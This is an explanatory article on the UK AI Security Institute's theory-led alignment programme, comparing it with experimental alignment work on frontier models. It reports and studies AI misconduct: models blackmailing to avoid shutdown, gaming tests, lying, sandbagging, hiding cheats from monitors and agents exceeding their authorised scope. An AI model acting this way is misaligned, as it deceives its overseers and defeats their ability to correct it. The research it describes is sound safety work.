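# The theory-led alignment strategy of the UK AI Security Institute

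## The institute, its alignment team and the ideas they work with

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies the risks of advanced AI and tests leading models before companies release them. In May 2025 its alignment team published a plan for the more distant problem of training AI systems that people can trust even when the systems outperform their supervisors. The plan relied on complexity theory (what computers can feasibly work out), game theory (how players act when each one's best move depends on the others) and learning theory (when a machine can learn reliably from examples). About a year later the institute's chief scientist and other members of the team left to continue the work in a nonprofit.

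### A research institute inside a ministry

The UK government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. The minister responsible told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the staff had always worked on: serious risks with security implications, not freedom of speech or bias. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

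The institute has close ties to the Prime Minister's office. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute was still part of the same department at the end of November 2026, when its directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

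AISI's *Our Research Agenda* divides the institute's research into risks and solutions. The risk teams assess, for example, how much AI could help with cyber attacks or other crime, and whether a system could copy itself across the internet. In 2025 the Solutions group had three teams: Safeguard Analysis, Control and Alignment.

Safeguard Analysis deals with people who misuse a model. Its staff attack developers' defences, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters, and report the weaknesses. The control team prepares for the possibility that the model itself works against its operators. It designs monitors and restrictions that should hold even then, and tests them with a "red team" that plays the hostile model. The alignment team wants to stop AI systems from attempting harm in the first place.

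The institute has an alignment team because, according to its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, control methods do not reliably work past a certain level of capability. At some point, human auditors can no longer cope.

The teams also have different evidence to work with. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist until 2026, arranged these problems on a spectrum from existing risks to those yet to appear. Safeguards against misuse already exist, so researchers can try to break them. When the institute began its control research, no developer had control measures in place, so the team had to simulate some to attack. (OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors as control measures.) Alignment research is further along the spectrum, since much of it concerns systems that nobody has built.

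### From evaluations to a theory programme

Irving had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and officially started at the institute in April 2024. Most of the institute's technical work at that time was evaluations, which test what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalled that before accepting, he asked what he would work on if others already had evaluations covered. The reply was "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. He and his colleagues set up a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived and later split it into several teams.

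The institute released its research agenda on 6 May 2025 (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). The next day, the alignment team published a longer account of its part of the agenda. On 30 July, the UK government launched the Alignment Project, an international grant fund of over £15 million, which AISI later put at £27 million.

On 15 June 2026, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a weekly newsletter, reported that researchers from the alignment team had joined with Timaeus, an organisation that works on alignment theory, to form a nonprofit called Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) took its headline from the founders' judgement that "alignment is not on track". Irving, who left that year, gave family reasons and said he would keep advising the institute.

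### An assistant whose work nobody can check

The operator of a chemical plant might ask an AI research assistant whether any combination of the plant's switches can push the pressure past the safe limit. An hour later, the assistant answers "no" and provides 400 pages of analysis. The plant's engineers could follow any single page, but checking every step would take them longer than the project allows.

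The answer may be right, or it may be an innocent mistake. It may also reflect how the assistant was trained. Developers commonly train such systems by reward. A person or another model scores the system's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scorers could not check the substance of long reports, they will have rewarded reports that looked thorough. A more capable system might also give a false answer on purpose, to serve an aim that its training had instilled by accident.

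Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what the people responsible for it intend, even when it could do otherwise. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives a shorter definition, "making sure AI acts as intended", which doesn't mention that the system could do otherwise. The plant's engineers, for instance, want a true answer, but the assistant could give them a false one without their noticing.

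Scalable oversight is the search for ways to give correct training feedback on work that people cannot efficiently judge unaided. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists expertise, cost and time as the limits on human judgement. The engineers in the example have the expertise but lack the time, and however diligent they are, they cannot keep up if the number of things to check grows fast enough.

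### Finding an answer and checking one

Complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a plant has switches that are each either on or off. With 20 switches there are about a million combinations, with 40 about a trillion, and with 100 more than 10³⁰. A computer that tests a billion combinations a second would take under twenty minutes to test them all for the 40-switch plant, and about 40 trillion years for the 100-switch plant.

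If testing one combination of n switches in a simulation takes n² steps, 20 switches need 400 steps and 100 switches need 10,000. A method runs in polynomial time when its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A method whose steps grow like 2ⁿ takes exponential time. A problem is usually called tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it.

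Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. If someone claims that a dangerous combination exists, they can write it down, and the engineers need to simulate it only once. Finding it may mean going through all the combinations. Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible in general. This is the P versus NP question, and most specialists expect that some problems of this kind have no polynomial-time method.

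The assistant in the example, however, said that there is no dangerous combination. A claim of that sort comes with nothing short to exhibit.

### Debate as a training game

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a way to make such claims checkable. It is a training game in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human, or a model of a human, judges. In the plant, a second system would earn reward for showing that the first was wrong. If a dangerous combination exists, the second system can show it to the engineers, who can confirm the fault in a minute.

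Longer arguments need more rounds. The first system splits its case into several claims, and its opponent picks the one it disputes. The first system then splits that claim, and the two repeat the process until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to settle. If every claim splits into ten, six rounds narrow a case with a million final steps to a single step, and the judge reads only that one.

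AISI's alignment team described the aim as a game in which the winning strategy is to give honest and accurate answers. Game theorists can state this precisely using the idea of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose the plant has a dangerous combination and the first system always answers "no". An opponent able to find the combination will show it and win. The first system would then do better by telling the truth, so the false "no" cannot be part of an equilibrium.

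That reasoning depends on the opponent's ability to find the combination. If the search takes exponential time, the opponent fails and the false answer wins. Long arguments can have a worse form of the same weakness. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, and a dishonest debater may be able to build one in polynomial time even when an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute it. In May 2025 the team considered this problem unsolved, and serious enough that theory predicted debate would fail to produce even approximate honesty.

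A result about equilibrium describes a point that training may not reach. The team therefore wanted both an asymptotic guarantee and some reason to believe that real training reaches that point. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training process meets a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and model capacity.

### Honesty, rare errors and the safety case

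The team chose honesty as its first specification. Engineers could ask an honest system whether a planned action would cause harm, and could use it for further alignment research with less fear of sabotage. But an honest assistant can still be wrong, for example by overlooking a dangerous combination. Debate in its 2025 form rewarded correct answers, and the team listed a formal definition of honesty among its open problems.

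Learning theory usually guarantees success on most questions, at a rate of 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small tolerance for error. With ε at one in a thousand, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions gets about ten wrong. If those ten fall at random, most will probably do little damage, but a system able to choose where it errs could place all ten on the questions that decide whether the plant is safe. An average-case guarantee is therefore less reassuring for safety than a worst-case one, which covers every question. Computer scientists apply the same distinction to difficulty, since a search that is quick on a typical plant may be hopeless on the most awkward one.

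A safety case brings such pieces together. The control team drafted one for a hypothetical AI agent at work inside an AI company, with the aim of showing that the agent would not leak sensitive data. It depended on a red-team exercise that drew out the agent's real abilities, on control measures that worked as well in use as in testing, and on cautious predictions from the results. The alignment team preferred to write safety case sketches, drafts in which the missing evidence stands out as a list of research problems. Its sketch for debate had four claims:

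- Training has in fact taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers, provided that the systems play it well enough.
- The systems' behaviour stays similar once people put them to use.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for the purpose in hand.

The last of these would be hard to defend for the chemical plant, since one wrong answer might be enough to cause an accident. The claim that the game rewards correct answers is the natural one to try to prove. Whether training has worked, and whether behaviour will stay the same afterwards, are questions about real systems, which mathematics can currently do much less to answer.

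### Where the disagreement lies

One position is that theory should lead, because the systems that most worry the alignment team do not exist yet and tests on today's models may be too weak as evidence about them. On this view, researchers should first establish what a training method could guarantee. The team held a moderate form of this view. It expected proofs to be one part of a safety case, alongside tests of behaviour and model internals, and it planned its own experiments.

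Others would prioritise experiments on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A theorem about ideal players may be of little use to engineers working on a real neural network, and many faults appear only when somebody trains a system and examines it. The history of debate partly supports this view, because the team itself credited experiments with exposing the problem of obfuscated arguments.

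Another objection is that government is a poor place to do this research, whichever method it prioritises. Irving granted in *Reflections on AISI* that some work is easiest to do inside an AI company because it needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) or white-box access (access to a model's weights and internal activations). When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged there. He later called that "a bad take", because independent groups had far more room for useful work than he had supposed.

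The institute also depends on companies' goodwill for access to models, because it has no legal power to compel them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They reported that in autumn 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days. They also advised the institute against becoming a research funder. Their main concern was testing models before release. Lack of access hinders experiments more than proofs, because a mathematician can study debate without any company's weights.

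## The case for putting theory first

In May 2025, AISI wrote that no known technical measure stays reliable once AI systems pass general human ability. Its alignment team started from this premise. A method that works on present systems might stop working on later ones, so the team wanted evidence that would still hold for those later systems.

### Evidence from weaker systems

Suppose the owner of the chemical plant tests the research assistant on 1,000 questions about small installations, and engineers confirm that it got 998 right. The score covers only questions that engineers can check. The test could not include the question about the full plant, because nobody knew the answer. The team saw the same difficulty in its own planned experiments. Tasks that people can easily oversee may suit alignment methods unusually well, and may hide the ways those methods fail.

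Irving gave a longer version of the argument after he left the institute, in the podcast interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (Reed, 2026). He recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that its developers had trained to answer factual questions without racist remarks. They later trained it on poetry. Its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it would write racist poems.

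Irving's other example in the 80,000 Hours interview was the board game Go. A program trained against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A human supervisor who can no longer follow a system's work is like the weak opponent.

Reed objected that Sparrow was a weak model, and that a much more capable one would surely apply the lesson to poems. Irving agreed that stronger models probably generalise better, but thought developers were relying on this too heavily. His examples show that a model can behave well on one kind of task and badly on another, though they don't show how often a stronger model would fail.

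Engineers usually cope with incomplete evidence by trial and error, but Irving doubted that this would work for alignment. He imagined a developer of superintelligent systems (systems well beyond human ability) that fails one time in five to make a new model capable and one time in five to make it aligned. The developer would eventually notice a weak model and fix the training, but a misaligned one might take control before anyone could correct it. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one misaligned model over five generations is 67%.

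Developers could instead stack several imperfect safeguards. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through. But according to the published outline of The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026), Irving warned that existing safety measures may fail together. If all three layers missed the same attacks, one in ten would still get through.

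Theory lets researchers study a system before anyone has built it. They model a superintelligent system mathematically, for instance as one that is very fast and has better rules of thumb than people but is still limited, and work out whether a training method would succeed on it. This is extrapolation too, and the model's assumptions may be wrong. Irving took encouragement from physics, where a theory of steel beams doesn't require a theory of atoms. He hoped that a theory of alignment could similarly ignore most details of the neural network.

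### Between testing and full proof

Other researchers who distrusted testing wanted full mathematical proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building AI systems that provably satisfy requirements set by people, and called this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divided such proposals into three components. For the chemical plant, a world model would describe the pipes, valves and reactions mathematically. A safety specification would require that the pressure never exceed the limit. A verifier would produce an auditable proof that the AI system meets the specification within the world model.

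The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state research funder, made a similar bet. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, it said that testing would not be reliable enough to certify advanced AI. It wanted researchers to begin building world models that would eventually cover physical processes and the social conditions for human flourishing.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objected that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. If the model leaves out a corroded valve, the plant can still explode despite a valid proof.

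Irving had doubts about such proposals in 2024, and a year later the team wrote in its agenda that full formal verification "may be too hard to realistically achieve". Irving (2025) still saw two uses for verification that do not require proving how a trained network will behave in the world. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a message to users of the proof-checking language Lean, he listed hardening the ordinary software that safety depends on and checking safety results that are already pure mathematics.

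The team settled on asymptotic guarantees as a compromise. Full verification would require establishing facts about a particular network and its surroundings, while a theorem about a training process can be proved without looking inside a network. But a developer can't determine from the theorem alone whether a particular training run had enough data, time or capacity for the guarantee to hold.

The team's other requirement was evidence that training converges on the equilibrium in the theorem. A model could prevent this by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) or by exploration hacking (avoiding a well-rewarded behaviour so that training never reinforces it). If the second system in the plant debate never tries to expose a false "no", it never earns the reward for exposing one, however long training lasts.

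Learning theory has proofs of convergence, but the team noted that they hold only for convex problems, where the errors form a single bowl and every step downhill leads towards the bottom. A neural network's errors form a landscape with many valleys. The team hoped that singular learning theory, a branch of the subject closer to real networks, would help, but admitted that a safety case based on asymptotic guarantees was still far off.

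### Why honesty came first

A safety guarantee needs a precisely defined property, and "does what its operators intend" is too vague for a theorem. The team chose honesty partly because other kinds of safety probably depend on it. A deceptive superintelligent system could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. The team also thought that many routes to large-scale harm involve deception.

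Honesty also looked more tractable than other goals. Researchers can be fairly precise about it and sometimes verify it. Other theory programmes already had a similar goal, including the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI.

The existing theorems about debate cover correctness rather than honesty, so they guarantee nothing on questions that have no perfect answer. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of problems for outside researchers, suggested a first formal definition of honesty. It requires that no small circuit (a short computation of a specified type) can tell the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. The circuit's advantage over chance can be at most proportional to ε, the tolerance for error.

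If a small circuit could pick out the wrong answers, the system had a warning sign that took little computation to check, but answered as if it didn't. Otherwise, the errors look more like honest mistakes. For a plant too large to search, a guarantee that no small circuit can pick out the errors should make debate return the assistant's best guess, whereas the current theorems would allow any answer.

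The team claimed only that honesty addresses "a reasonable portion" of the risks. An honest system could still do harm openly, or in ways that nobody thought to ask about.

### Problems that nobody picks up

The team also argued that good evidence that a human-level system is aligned would take theory, experiments and engineering, and that each depends on the others. A theoretical protocol, for example, is of no use until someone finds an efficient way to run it. Researchers in one area can't easily see these connections, so in AISI's view they drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect others that matter just as much.

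The proposed remedy was to turn each alignment proposal into a safety case sketch, find the gaps, and offer each gap as a separate problem to people with the right training. One such problem is "eliciting bad contexts", the search for inputs that would make a model misbehave. Researchers who study models' internals can work on it without decoding an entire network, and researchers on scalable oversight can work on their own part on the assumption that someone will solve it.

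Some of the problems on the institute's list need little knowledge of AI. One is to prove that a certain part of a debate protocol needs exponential time, or to find a counterexample. The institute also hoped that outsiders would find new concepts. It gave the example of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that made information theory far more tractable once mathematicians had defined it.

The team estimated that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as alignment had at the time. It gave no count to support the figure, and it admitted that many problems on its own list were "not concrete enough to work on yet". The estimate may still be right, since it also covered problems from other groups, such as ARC. But some of the new theorists would first have to turn a vague question into a mathematical one.

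The team said that most of the problems don't depend on one another, so many people could work on them at once. But a safety case needs all its essential parts. If it had twenty, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of completing the case would be about 12%. Backup approaches for each part would improve those odds.

Neglect is also only weak evidence of an opportunity, since researchers avoid some problems because they are hopeless. The team's criticism could also be applied to its own work, because its first sketch concerned debate, a method Irving had helped invent.

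A commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work, but thought many of the subproblems would be useful anyway. The commenter also doubted that researchers could define every important notion in advance, such as systematic human error, since every error is systematic in a detailed enough model. The team replied that it could use a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions. The debate would then report uncertainty if errors on some set of questions of that size could change the answer.

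### Adversaria and Basinland

In October 2025, Irving made the case to outside specialists in a keynote at a conference the institute organised with FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. Lau's *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* is a written version of the talk. Irving's main uncertainty was how hard alignment is, and he borrowed a way of thinking about it from cryptography.

In 1995, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds. They differ in how hard it is to solve problems whose answers are easy to check, and in whether people can use that difficulty to keep secrets.

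| World | Problems with easily checked answers | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | All have efficient solutions | Impossible |
| Heuristica | Some cases are hard, but typical ones are easy | Impossible |
| Pessiland | Typical cases are hard, but nobody can build secrets from them | Impossible |
| Minicrypt | Hard cases can hide secrets | Possible for people who already share a key |
| Cryptomania | Hard cases can also support key exchange | Possible even for strangers on a public channel |

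Nobody has proved which world is the real one. The scheme is useful because it shows which unanswered questions matter most.

Irving described two extreme worlds for alignment. In one, Adversaria, training produces capable systems that exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. For example, if a plant's owner rewards a system for low pressure readings, the system tampers with the gauge. One weak point can be fatal, and a partial solution is dangerous because it gives false confidence. People in this world would need more time, a much deeper science of intelligence, and tight restrictions on deployment.

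In Basinland, alignment is hard, but the system does not work against its developers. Training has "basins of attraction", each like a bowl in which a marble released anywhere rolls to the bottom. If developers get a model close enough to good behaviour, further training and help from other AI systems move it the rest of the way. Partial solutions add up, and engineers can look for good basins and learn to steer models into them. They would still need to monitor the models, because Irving's Basinland is "not safe, only non-adversarial".

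The parallel with Impagliazzo is loose. His worlds depend on fixed mathematical facts, whereas which of Irving's worlds comes about may depend partly on how developers train and deploy AI. Cryptographers can also state exactly what would rule out Algorithmica. Irving's questions, such as which training methods produce robust alignment, are not yet precise enough for an answer to settle which world applies, a limitation acknowledged in the written version of the talk.

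The case for theory also differs between the two worlds. In Adversaria, researchers need worst-case reasoning, which complexity theorists and cryptographers do well. But the guarantees the team hoped for would be too weak there, because the system could choose where to make its rare errors. In Basinland, occasional errors matter less, so these guarantees might be good enough. They might also be unnecessary if engineers could find the good basins by experiment.

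Theory would still be useful in Basinland. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some training methods may have no good equilibrium, so that a system trained hard enough goes wrong from almost any starting point. A proof could rule out such a method before anyone used it on a powerful model. He also thought that researchers would not be able to specify a superintelligent system's goals precisely in time, and that the only hope was a target with some room for error. He was therefore hoping for something like Basinland, where the argument for worst-case theory is weaker.

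Since nobody knows which world is real, Irving favoured research that would help in both. Tools for examining a model's internals, for example, could expose a hostile system in Adversaria or help map the basins in Basinland.

### Cryptography as a precedent

Irving argued for optimism on the grounds that a few ideas can transform a field. Public-key cryptography depends on operations that are easy to perform and hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. A handful of such ideas allows people who have never met to communicate in secret.

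His other example was the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem. Under this theorem, anyone with a proof that a checkable answer exists can rewrite the proof so that a reader needs to look at only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the claim is false, the check catches it at least half the time, so a false claim has less than one chance in a billion of passing thirty independent checks.

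The theorem could help the plant's engineers with the assistant's 400-page report only if the report were a formal proof, in which every step follows a fixed rule. The report is mostly prose and judgement, and nobody knows how to rewrite an ordinary engineering argument as a formal proof.

Irving argued that alignment had received only a few thousand person-years of work, mostly on a handful of approaches, so a new one was more likely to change the field than it would be in a mature field. That is plausible, but his examples are successes chosen in hindsight. They omit problems like P versus NP, which computer scientists have worked on for decades without settling.

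Cryptographers can also choose which mathematical problem to rely on, and drop it if someone breaks it, while alignment researchers have to work with whatever systems AI companies train. Experts spend years trying to break codes, but nobody can yet test an alignment method against a superintelligent system.

Even with these advantages, cryptographers make mistakes. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects* who had worked on provable security recalled that proofs often turned out to be wrong, or to use the wrong definition of "secure". A proof about honesty could fail in the same ways. The history of cryptography is a reason to think a few theorists could make a large difference, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are to do so in alignment.

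### The value of a negative result

In the keynote, Irving accepted that all the research the institute was funding might fail. He thought evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would still be valuable, because it would inform policy, deployment decisions, and estimates of how much time people need.

He later told 80,000 Hours that theorists already celebrate this kind of result. Three of the best-known results about P versus NP are barriers called relativisation, algebrisation and natural proofs. Each shows that a broad class of methods can't settle the question. A similar result in alignment could save researchers from a hopeless approach, or support the case for slowing down.

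A proof that a problem is hard may apply only to the worst cases, while typical cases are easy, as in Heuristica. A company could reasonably reply that its models are not the worst case. The proof would be more convincing if the same obstacle appeared in experiments, as obfuscated arguments did when people debated physics problems.

### What theory cannot do alone

The team's plan also needed experiments to check whether its assumptions hold for real models, and engineering to make the methods efficient enough to use. Irving defended simplified models in the keynote but acknowledged that they leave things out. For example, a complexity theorist may be able to show that a task is tractable without explaining why neural networks learn it in practice.

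He also thought scalable oversight would need white-box methods as well. Debate assesses a system by its outputs, and a system can learn good behaviour too slowly or find a shortcut that fails on new tasks. Researchers who examine the system's internals might catch some of these problems, but they would still need people to tell them which behaviour is good or bad.

The human judges in a debate make mistakes. The theorems about debate take human judgement as an input, so experiments with people are needed to establish how often the judges are wrong and whether clever arguments mislead them in predictable ways.

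## The case for putting experiments on frontier models first

Other researchers would let experiments on frontier models, rather than theorems, set the direction of alignment research. Jan Leike leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he argued that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" with this experimental approach.

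### Faults found and fixed between releases

In 2025, Leike had been nervous enough about the risks of reinforcement learning to write an internal memo. Developers were using much more of it, and he feared that models would pick up goals of their own and deceive people to pursue them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 already gamed the tests often on programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

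Anthropic measures such behaviour through automated auditing. An auditor model receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to provoke the target model into misbehaving. A judge model then scores the transcript. Leike considered this method very imperfect but the best available. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Models from OpenAI and Google improved too.

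Anthropic's researchers used fairly simple remedies against blackmail and similar acts by models working on their own. They wrote new training examples and added new tasks and reward data to the reinforcement learning. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the audits found almost no such behaviour.

The models might have learned to recognise audits and behave well only during them. Anthropic's researchers used white-box methods to estimate how much this mattered. For Opus 4.5, they traced much of the model's awareness of tests to one training dataset, which no theorem about training would have identified, and removed that dataset. The final model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, which is hard to explain if it behaved well mostly because it knew it was being tested. Leike concluded that test awareness played a minor part, though he could not say whether this was true of other companies'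 models.

### What models learn from human text

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research and FAR.AI, went further and left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argued that a language model learns what people consider good and bad during pretraining, when it learns to predict vast amounts of human writing, and that later training quickly pushes it towards the good. His view resembles Irving's Basinland, with pretraining as the step that drops the marble into the right bowl.

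One of his examples was an experiment by Apollo, a group that tests models for deception. A model played a stock trader whose managers were pressing for results, and it traded on an illegal tip about a merger. Misbehaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged such trades and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged them. Garriga-Alonso took this to mean that the model had been trying to do what its managers wanted.

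That is only partly reassuring. At the chemical plant, such an assistant might answer "no" because it had inferred that the owner didn't want to halt production. The engineers would need to know in advance which instruction to add.

He also thought developers could fail many times and try again. New models require enormous investment and improve on their predecessors gradually, so he did not expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage. This challenges Irving's doubts about trial and error. If a misaligned model is only slightly more capable than the last one, its developer can probably notice the fault and retrain it.

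Even some supporters of mathematical proof became more optimistic. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, Transformer reported. His new estimate assumed no further progress on alignment. But a 5% chance of extinction is still very high. Garriga-Alonso, in his profile for the research programme MATS, limited his claim to models "in the current paradigm" and expected future models to pose alignment risks that researchers would have to forecast.

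### Models built to misbehave

A developer changes many things between releases, so an improved audit score doesn't show which change helped. To compare remedies properly, researchers build models with a known fault. They call these "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other simple species that biologists study. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described them as "a testing ground for iteration".

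Suppose researchers want a model that lies about safety when a deadline is close. They could write a few thousand questions about chemical plants, with example answers that falsely say the plant is safe when the question mentions a deadline and are true otherwise. Further training on these examples teaches an ordinary model to lie in this way. The researchers then use new questions to confirm that the model lies near deadlines, tells the truth otherwise, and has kept its general abilities.

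Next, the researchers make several copies of the model, apply a different remedy to each, and leave one untreated. Because they planted the fault, they know what a successful remedy should remove. If the untreated copy lies on 80% of new deadline questions, one treated copy on 40% and another on 10%, the remedy used on the last copy looks best. They should also reword the deadline, in case the remedy has only taught the model to be honest when the deadline is phrased one way.

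A habit planted in a model organism may be easier or harder to remove than one that a model develops in ordinary training. Model organisms are therefore better evidence that a remedy can fail than that it will work on a real model.

### Automated researchers against human ones

AI systems can search for remedies themselves when they have a reliable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The targets were small public models that already had these faults to some degree, so nobody had to plant them.

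For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and code. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

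The evaluator scored each method on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A method that raised a model's honesty score from 40 to 70 out of 100 had achieved half the possible improvement. The evaluator combined each method's shares of the possible improvement using a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score than an ordinary average would. Shares of 80% and 20% on two benchmarks give 40% instead of 50%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

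The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In automated audits with longer conversations, the treated models did better in almost every comparison. The variety of benchmarks mattered, since agents that worked towards only one benchmark did not find a remedy that generalised.

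Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The participants covered seven of the ten faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to get ahead. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while participants were paid $150 an hour.

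Chen and colleagues did not treat the result as a direct comparison because the conditions favoured the agents. Each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs after every result. There were about four human ideas per fault and roughly 150 scored methods from the agents, and the highest of 150 noisy scores will overstate how good that method is. They did find that agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

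In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% in the audits. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some of that training, and the audits covered only the ten faults, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples can align a model in general.

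A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and actions helped identify confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it made its training data resemble the benchmark or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of the 39 became a reported result. But these agents made little effort to hide their cheating, and the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

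### When a penalty teaches concealment

In 2026, agents from leading companies acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents. OpenAI agents being tested attacked Hugging Face's systems, and a Claude agent deceived people outside a test run by the institute. These models were newer than the ones whose progress had encouraged Leike. Good scores in short audits had evidently not ruled out serious misconduct by agents with more freedom to act.

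Supporters of experiments can also point out that tests revealed these problems. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in the OpenAI case. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in the interview *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026) that the case "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Developers can learn from such a warning, but only if the next model doesn't just become better at hiding such behaviour.

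Paul Christiano raised this problem in Toronto in November 2026, in the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and now leads the Alignment Research Center. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, summarised Christiano's argument that developers' methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, models "sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop".

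Suppose a model gains one point for an undetected cheat, loses one for a detected cheat, and gets zero for an honest failure. If its developers detect 90% of crude cheats but only 10% of subtle ones, a crude cheat scores −0.8 points on average and a subtle one scores +0.8. Training will then discourage crude cheating and reward subtle cheating.

If the model went from 100 crude cheats to 100 subtle ones, its developers would see detected cases fall from 90 to 10, which would look like progress. An audit of only the model's outputs could show the same false progress, which is why Anthropic's white-box checks on Opus 4.5 matter. Those checks are evidence that training sometimes does remove a fault, but they would be less useful against a model that had learned to hide its aims from them too.

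Tests can also lose their value when models notice they are being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in his last lecture that systems already adjust their behaviour to suit what they think an evaluator wants. According to the published summary of Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders and fixes for cheating to work for the next few generations of models. But he thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

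### Work that people can no longer check

Each camp accepts part of the other's case. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". Leike accepted that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. When people can no longer do that, he wrote, developers would be improving a score that they could neither inspect nor fully trust.

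They disagree about whether success on today's models predicts success after that point. Leike argues that people only need to build an AI researcher that is about as good as they are and trustworthy enough to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Human alignment researchers could check it because alignment research is their own field, and the AI could then work out how to align its more capable successors.

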